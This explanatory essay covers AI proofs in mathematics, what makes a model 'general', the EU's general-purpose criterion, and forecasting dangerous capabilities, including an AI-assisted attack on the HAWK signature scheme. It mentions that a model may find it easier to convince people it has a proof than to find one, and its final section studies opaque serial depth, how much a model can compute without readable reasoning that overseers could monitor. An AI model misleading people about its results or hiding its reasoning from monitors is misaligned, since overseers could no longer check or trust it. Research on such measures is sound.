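When people or programs can recognize a right answer, a model can afford to be wrong most of the time. Suppose it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.99^k

If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of proving it at least once in 300 attempts. A program that checks proofs can discard the failures and return a correct one. Without a checker, the user would get 300 answers, about three of them right, and no way to tell which. Checkable answers also help in training, because developers can automatically reward a model when it is right.

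The Jacobian counterexample was the easiest to check because it needs only arithmetic. Checking the unit distance proof required experts in number theory. The lower bound for matrix multiplication covers every possible method, so it can't be checked by trying an example, and a reader has to trust either all 111 pages or a formal proof. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that it had not formalized in Lean, after somebody found a sign error. Wood warns that a model will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

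For most requests to a language model, such as those for legal advice or a business plan, no program can verify the answer. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they do on problems with checkable answers, and success in mathematics may not carry over to these requests.

### Announced successes

A single success refutes the claim that no language model can do something. The unit distance result, for instance, refutes the claim that language models can't solve a prominent open problem on their own. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that they can't invent fundamentally new methods, because the mathematical tools already existed. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged this in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The lower bound for matrix multiplication is a better test of the narrower claim, since Maier describes its argument as new.

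No number of successes can prove that a model can solve every problem. Even calculating its success rate requires knowing how many times it failed. The 372 results from OpenAI's model would represent a success rate of 93% if it tried 400 problems, but less than 1% if it tried 40,000.

Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, as Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture summarized in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It is also unclear how much mathematicians guided the model and how much of a solution was already in the literature. In an extreme example from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of the Erdős problems that models "solved" early in the year turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese competition.

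In one project, a model screened 700 conjectures that a database listed as open, and 13 were counted as successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate, because some of the 13 were answers found in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 conjectures were actually open.

The successes also came from a narrow range of mathematics at first. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted in August 2026 that the greatest successes had been answers to Erdős's problems. In May, Daniel Litt called AI's effect on algebraic geometry minimal but expected that to change soon. The Jacobian counterexample, a result in that field, came two months later.

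### Success rates on fixed lists

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided most of these problems by fixing their list in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked 68 open conjectures that seemed especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable settled none.

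Astra settled three more problems in further attempts, some with larger budgets. One, which Erdős first posed in 1931, concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this.

The repeated attempts are more informative than the 3% average because they show that Astra's chance of success varied widely between conjectures. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It succeeded in four of ten attempts on three others, and in none of 172 attempts on 56 more. If it had had even a 2% chance on each of those 172 attempts, it would have been about 97% likely to succeed at least once. Astra could reliably settle a few of these conjectures, but most were far beyond its ability at that budget.

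First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. The known solutions to the ten problems in its third batch were at most 12 pages long. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra solved seven of them within 24 hours and without human input, while a system built on an open-weight model solved none. The same family of model scored 3% on the test described above and 70% on this one, partly because the earlier test consists of problems that people found too hard, and partly because only that test demands formal proofs.

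A score of zero doesn't always reflect a lack of mathematical ability. The system in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems, including number 125. *h1* (2026) describes another system that failed on number 125 in all 16 attempts, each time because the proof-checking software timed out.

Answers are harder to grade outside mathematics. A change to a program can pass every automatic test and still be badly written, so the coding company Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, using standards the maintainers define (*Introducing FrontierCode*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This may not mean that maintainers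 would accept 49.1% of its changes, because the main score in version 1.1 was an average mark over five runs per task, with zero for any run that failed an essential requirement (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

Language models have had partial success at physical tasks, which require a body as well as an answer. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model that wasn't built to control robots, but a 39% failure rate would be dangerous in a job such as nursing.

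A model that leads in one field doesn't necessarily lead in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on indices that combine many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 for mathematics, but its 164 for software engineering is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Tools, attempts and long chains of thought

The model that settled the unit distance problem produced its proof in one go, after a long chain of thought. Persistence seems to matter too. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after OpenAI's prompt told it not to give up. (The conjecture states that any network that no single cut link can break apart has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice.)

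Astra had far more help with the 68 conjectures. It could run code, use algebra software, test its proofs in Lean, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers. Its successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours. Some of this help may not have been useful, since neither the papers nor the more elaborate setup improved accuracy on an earlier benchmark. Tsoukalas and colleagues likewise found that a basic program that alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean could repeat their agent's successes on the Erdős problems, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

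More computation produces more solutions, but the cost per solution rises. Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, which runs Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888, 52 times as much. On the 68 conjectures, the benchmark run cost about $10,000 per success. With all further attempts included, the five successes cost more than $44,000 each.

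## What people mean when they call a model general

GPT-6 Astra solved most of the problems in First Proof's third batch but very few of the 68 open conjectures. Whether a model with this record is general depends on what "general" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

A model can be general in the sense that it accepts any problem put to it, which is called input universality. Establishing this takes little evidence, since anyone can type in problems from many fields and see whether the system accepts them. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that relied on simple pattern matching, would pass this test.

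A model can also be general in the range of tasks it does competently. The evidence for this is good results in many fields, on tasks that nobody picked because the model does well on them. It also matters who writes the prompts. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) complained that reports of GPT-3's abilities usually relied on selected tasks and the best prompts, and counted right answers even if nonsense followed. When ordinary people wrote the prompts, the researchers found that GPT-3 had a limited understanding of what they wanted, and judged such models far from general-purpose. Current models follow requests much better, but testing them with ordinary people's prompts is still sensible.

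In a third sense, a system is general if it could learn any task given enough time and memory. Supporting this claim requires evidence about what the system can learn, as well as what it can represent.

The fourth sense is efficiency at new tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his argument, developers can produce that skill with enough training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two models win 90% of their games at a new card game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. Chollet's measure favours the first. To measure this efficiency, researchers need tasks that are new to the model, which are hard to find when its training text covers so much.

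A system can be general in one of these senses but not another. A newborn can learn a great deal, though it can do almost nothing competently yet. A model with fixed weights may handle many tasks well but retain nothing from one conversation to the next.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both at length.

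LeCun thinks human intelligence is specialized and only seems general because people don't notice the problems they can't handle. For example, he says people play chess badly compared with machines because their brains lack the memory to search through many lines of play. He and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing. People can adapt to other tasks, but only within limits, so even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

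Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues take "universal" to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and foundation models (large models trained on broad data) meet this standard because they are approximate Turing machines. He grants that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. He finds it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the 747 at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

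The two disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that finite systems specialize. LeCun's chess example is about how well people do a task, while generality in the second sense is about how many tasks they can do competently. Carlsen, for example, can lose to a computer at chess and still hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn to drive.

LeCun and his co-authors make a stronger argument by counting possible problems. A yes-or-no question about 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and specifying an arbitrary set of answers takes one bit for each. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so its weights can represent less than one in 2^(10³⁰) of the possible sets. But nearly all of the others are patternless lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to compute.

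### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits what any method can learn from examples alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting.

Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would guess that it leaves every number alone, so the answer is 0. But the rule

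x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19

fits the three examples equally well and turns 0 into 9. Sixteen numbers are still unobserved, and each could become any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ rules fit the examples, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them turn 0 into 0, and the same number turn 0 into 9, or into any other value. Whatever a learner predicts, it is wrong for 18 out of every 19 of these rules. If all of them are equally likely, every learning method does no better than chance on the numbers it hasn't seen.

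A learner that beats chance therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some rules over others that doesn't come from the examples. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning this bias from past experience. Predicting the next kind of rule from earlier problems is itself a learning problem, and every possible next rule is consistent with equally many patterns.

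They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in a huge population has a fixed rule of this kind. A number comes up each day, and only the creatures whose rule leaves it unchanged survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, every survivor has a rule that leaves those three unchanged. If the original population contained all rules in equal proportion, only one in 19 of these survivors gets through the fourth day. Selection improves the odds only if suitable rules were overrepresented from the beginning.

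Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from the theorem that no system can feasibly do well at everything. That is correct, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the related conclusion that any claim of general learning presupposes some range of tasks, stated or not. But Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that specialists outperform generalists. That doesn't follow, because the theorem gives every possible rule equal weight, when in the real world some rules are more likely than others.

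Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some given data. Most possible data have no program much shorter than themselves. For instance, at most one bit string in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. But the researchers compressed the labels of many real datasets far below their original size, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

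They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even outside the field a network was designed for. In one experiment, they turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The networks generalized well, although the images had no spatial structure. If real problems also tend to have simple patterns, a single learner with this bias can handle many of them, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

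Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for specialization on the grounds that spreading a finite amount of computation over more tasks leaves less for each. Their example is AlphaFold, a system built only to predict the shapes of proteins. This argument is convincing when tasks have little in common, but training on one task can also help with another. For instance, the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was not a mathematics specialist.

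### Able to learn anything in principle

Taken literally, Hassabis's standard is impossible for any learner that a computer can run. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, a computer can produce a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. It does this by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. More time, memory or data would not help the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs all possible programs and favours short ones, avoids this problem only because no computer can run it.

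The sequence is contrived, and a different program could predict it easily. So Hassabis probably means the weaker claim that, for each computable task, the system would learn it under some circumstances. That standard is too easy to meet. A program that merely stores every example it sees can learn any task with finitely many inputs, given enough memory and data. To learn to answer a yes-or-no question about 100-bit inputs, it would need about 10³⁰ examples.

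The comparison with Turing machines doesn't establish general problem-solving ability, because it concerns what a system can carry out, not what it can learn. Researchers' three meanings of "universal" differ on a similar point, and a transformer could compute Abbe and colleagues' cycle task but failed to learn it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raises the issue of speed in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A universal Turing machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, so universality doesn't guarantee intelligence if intelligence includes responding in time.

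Hassabis's remark about chess and the 747 is better evidence because it concerns what people have actually learned to do. It shows that a bias shaped by hunting and gathering also suits a huge range of other problems. But chess and the 747 took many people many centuries to invent, and they are evidence about brains, so a claim that foundation models are general needs separate evidence of what those models have learned to do.

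Hassabis doesn't treat the Turing argument as proof that such a record exists. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said a month later at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The missing abilities he listed include learning continually and learning from a few examples, which belong to the fourth sense of "general".

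### Has general intelligence arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They set aside LeCun's view that even humans lack general intelligence, which they call coherent but remote from most discussion of AI.

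In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson explains how they apply the definition. They look for breadth, meaning abilities in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Perfection isn't required, since no human knows everything, and neither is a humanlike way of thinking. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one such test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
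2. The expert tier requires olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all people. They add that people judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that demanding more of a machine is unfair.

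This argument concerns the second sense of "general". It is reasonable for tasks that a person can do through text, but less convincing for others. Chen and colleagues dismiss the lack of a body as irrelevant, pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But Daniel Story objects, in another comment on Daily Nous, that they began with the tasks humans can do, and some of those involve moving about in the world. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with its own history.

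They also disregard efficiency, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but someone choosing which of them should learn a new game would want to know how long each took to learn chess.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects in the same discussion that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, a large enough look-up table could reply sensibly to anything typed on a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This objection matters less for problem solving, because a table with all the right answers would solve the problems whether or not it was intelligent. Someone must also have known the answers to fill in the table, so it couldn't have produced proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades.

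Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which benchmark scores don't establish. Developers may train models on material very similar to the tests, and a model that does well on a test may do badly when conditions change slightly. In one experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or explicitly marked as uncertain, the models still gave confident verdicts and people tended not to.

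Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount the first AI solutions to Erdős problems as fast recombination of known techniques. Later results, especially the lower bound for matrix multiplication, have weakened that point. But a mathematical proof is little evidence of how a model would handle an unusual patient or a badly documented machine, so it is still reasonable to ask for evidence from unfamiliar situations.

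### Scoring ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to replace such arguments with a measurement. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their list of ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of human test scores. Each ability counts for 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

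| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models accept any problem in text, but their scores differ by 30 points. The total can still be misleading. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90, even though it could not remember a new colleague's name the next day. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the theorems that models proved in 2026 could not have raised the score.

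Another problem is that the tests were originally designed for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody has established whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people. For example, repeating a list of digits tests a person's memory, but a language model can reread the list.

GPT-5 is well behind current models, so its score is weak evidence about them. But its zero for storing memories matches a complaint that people at the laboratories still make. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, said later in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. According to The Decoder, he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

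### The European Commission's criterion

Regulators need a definition that a company can apply without settling any of this. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is the second sense of "general". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks, and offers a criterion that is easier to check. A model that meets both of these conditions is probably general-purpose:

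- Its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose a threshold of 10²³ operations because developers use roughly that many to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. Such a model would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token.

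The Commission includes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it holds that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. The criterion therefore concerns what a model produces and differs from input universality, which is about what a model accepts. In both cases, language is evidence of competence at many tasks but is not itself that competence.

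The European Commission allows exceptions to its criterion in both directions. A model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't do a wide range of tasks competently, and a model that fails the criterion can still be general-purpose if it has both qualities. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ operations, is an example of the first exception. It meets the criterion because it generates text and its training used ten times the threshold, but it does only one job. Somebody could dictate any problem in mathematics or law to it, and it would write the problem down correctly without solving it. Models that only read text aloud or compose songs also meet the criterion but fall outside the definition for the same reason. A chess model trained with as much computation doesn't meet the criterion, because it generates neither language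 nor pictures.

The draft was more explicit that the evidence can be rebutted. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the draft set the threshold at 10²² and described the conditions as a "rebuttable presumption". The final version raises the threshold to 10²³ and uses the phrase "indicative criterion". The Commission explains that its examples of models below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups, which it did not think the law should cover.

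The European Commission's announcement of the guidelines, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), leaves out the exceptions, so it reads like a definition. But on its question-and-answer page, the Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". That page still gave the same threshold in April 2026. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

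GPT-3 shows how undemanding the criterion can be. It meets both conditions, because it generates text and OpenAI trained it with about 3 × 10²³ operations. Yet Casares and colleagues judged it far from general-purpose when ordinary people used it.

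## What the limits imply for forecasting dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is one that would let a model, or somebody using it, do serious harm, such as breaking the codes that protect bank transfers or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. People sometimes try to settle the difficult question of whether such capabilities will arrive with theorems about what language models can or can't compute. Two arguments of this kind leave out important steps. The first is that transformers can't compute X, so any danger that requires X is remote. The second is that a model can compute anything, so every dangerous capability will come.

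### From limits to safety

The theorems about transformers mostly concern inputs of unlimited length, while real inputs are bounded. An 80-layer model, for instance, could in principle track five cups through about 262,000 shuffles in a single pass. An attacker's problem also has a definite size, such as the number of lines in a flawed program or the number of bits in a secret key. To infer safety from these theorems, a forecaster would have to show that the dangerous task exceeds the length at which the limit takes effect, and nobody knows that length for practical tasks.

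The TC0 bound applies only to a model that must answer without intermediate steps or tools, and few people would use a model that way for a hard task.

Even a real and lasting limit may not reduce the danger, because some harms require only a narrow ability. A system that finds flaws in software is dangerous even if it can't plan a holiday, because its user can supply whatever else an attack requires.

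### The planning failures of 2024

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024) gives a careful version of the argument from limits to safety. It responds partly to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued that larger models might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The essay considers whether language models are capable of general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thought that also works in new situations. It gives the example that an AI system could hardly carry out a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting. The essay argues that if language models fundamentally lack general reasoning, and neither larger models nor tools can make up for it, then dangerous artificial general intelligence is at least one major breakthrough away.

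The essay doesn't claim that this limit exists. It cites Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem as evidence that transformers with a chain of thought are in principle capable of general reasoning, and it gives a 65% probability that the current approach, including tools, will lead to original AI research. But it also lists failures that seemed hard to explain if models could reason. The most striking came from Blocksworld, a family of puzzles in which the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. When researchers replaced the puzzles' usual words with unrelated ones, even the best models failed almost completely, although the underlying problems were identical.

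Three months later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Blocksworld test | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 problems with three to five blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same problems in unrelated words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same problems in random strings of characters | About 0% | 37.3% |
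| 110 undisguised problems that need at least 20 steps | Not reported | 23.6% |

In November the essay's author published a revision, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), which raised the probability of original AI research from 65% to 80%. (The revision lists 57.6% as the best earlier score on the undisguised problems, but another model had scored 62.6% without a solved example.) Eighteen months after the original essay, the author wrote that essentially all of its most convincing sceptical evidence had stopped holding for leading models within four months. On the page that introduces the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the author sees no fundamental architectural limit and gives an 80% probability that language models will learn to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, if progress continues as expected.

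The author still defends the claim that dangerous AI would be delayed if models were fundamentally unable to reason. The weak point was treating the failures of particular models as evidence of such an inability. A simple method solves any Blocksworld problem in at most two moves per block, by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. No theorem prevents a transformer with a chain of thought from using this method, so the failures reflected what the models had learned and how many steps they wrote, both of which OpenAI changed with o1.

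A tool would have overcome the failures even earlier. Valmeekam and colleagues ran Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, on the same 600 problems. It solved all of them, taking about a quarter of a second each, and solved all the disguised versions too. The researchers point out that language models are typically very good at translating a problem into the format such a program reads. Somebody who wanted a working plan in 2024 could therefore have used a model that planned badly to translate the problem, then had Fast Downward solve it.

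The revision overcorrects when it concludes that o1-preview's results should move everybody towards expecting language models to scale "straight to AGI". The model solved less than a quarter of the problems that needed long plans. When the researchers made 100 problems unsolvable, o1-preview recognized only 27 as impossible and wrote a complete, useless plan for 54. Later progress has favoured that expectation, but one model's improvement at stacking blocks was weak evidence for it.

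### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptography is a good test of the argument that the limits imply safety, because its security depends on problems being hard to compute. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher then developed a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

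HAWK starts with a very regular grid of points in many dimensions, called a lattice, and hides it with a transformation that an attacker has to undo. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key in HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, recovering the key would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years.

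The attack still takes exponential time, so breaking larger keys remains impractical. If someone had asked only whether breaking HAWK takes exponential time, the answer would have been yes both before and after the attack. But HAWK's designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would have made the scheme too inefficient to compete with others, so they withdrew it.

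Worst-case hardness didn't protect HAWK, because a problem can be hard for lattices in general but easier for the particular lattice a designer chooses. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK designer Léo Ducas said that the specific design had failed, not the underlying mathematics. Nor was there a proof that HAWK was hard to break. Cryptographers gain confidence in a scheme when many people try to break it and fail. This is sensible, but those failures are weaker evidence that the scheme will withstand an attacker with different strengths.

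Mythos did not need an insight far beyond those of human experts. Ducas told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. The researcher who worked with Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. This may be the most important detail for forecasting, because it suggests that a model can supply expertise an attacker lacks.

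HAWK isn't an isolated case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 full-strength ones. Anthropic notes that a year before the attack on HAWK, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

A result from November 2026 is nearly the opposite of HAWK. Using unreleased Claude models, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that in theory beats every known attack on the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the method is far slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum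 operations. Otto adds that the group expects improvements but leaves open whether they will make the attack practical.

An attack that was still exponential ended HAWK's candidacy, while a theoretical advance against two standards in use poses no current threat. A forecaster who looked only at the growth rate would have been misled in both cases, because the threat also depends on how much computation an attack needs at the relevant key size.

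### From universality to danger

With unlimited steps and memory, a suitably prompted model can carry out any computation, so every dangerous capability that consists of computing something is possible in principle. Some people conclude that all of these capabilities will appear.

This skips learning. The universality theorems guarantee only that suitable weights or a suitable prompt exist, not that training or users will find them.

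A model may also learn a dangerous skill without direct training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%, and The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. Most of the improvement between the two Kimi models therefore didn't depend on the removed material. It probably came from general skill at reading and writing code, which developers can't remove without ruining the product.

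Universality also doesn't mean that a model can solve a problem with the time and data available. Mythos sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and the weakened version uses seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. Even with the speedup, the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion messages per second, that would take more than a trillion years, so a Turing-complete model could carry out the attack only in principle, as could a person with a pencil.

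Some harms require more than computation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. Such tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model and follow it. The researchers therefore ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

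Hong and colleagues describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind, and they registered their statistical plan before learning which participants had received help from a model. The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test does not translate directly into ability in the lab.

The study doesn't show that models never help. With two equal groups of about 76 people, even an observed rise in success from 50% to 65% would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models tested were also much less capable than those of late 2026, and the participants were novices. A trained biologist already has the manual skills, so a model that supplies missing knowledge might help a biologist more than a novice.

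### Opaque serial depth

The theorems are more useful for comparing designs. An ordinary transformer doing a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must eventually write something people can read. Other designs may let a model do much more before it produces anything readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this difference using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of dependent operations that a model can carry out without passing through an intermediate result that people can read.

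To calculate it, the researchers represent the model as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. They mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens, and find the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. Summing n numbers adds about log₂ n gates to a path, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

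They illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units and one output.

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result. That is two operations.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (one operation), adds the four results in pairs (two) and applies the function (one). That is four operations.
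3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one) and adds the results (two). That is three operations.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because a different circuit might compute the same function with fewer operations in sequence. The definition uses the shallowest possible circuit but excludes enormous ones, because otherwise a giant table of answers would make every model count as shallow.

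Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with T for the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the model's maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

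The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 operations to the largest model's roughly 11,000. The researchers also released a program that does the calculation in seconds instead of hours, though its bounds for these models are 27% to 29% higher.

Changing a model's architecture can matter far more than changing its size. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, T is the number of tokens and C is the number of intermediate steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

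| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable notes | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
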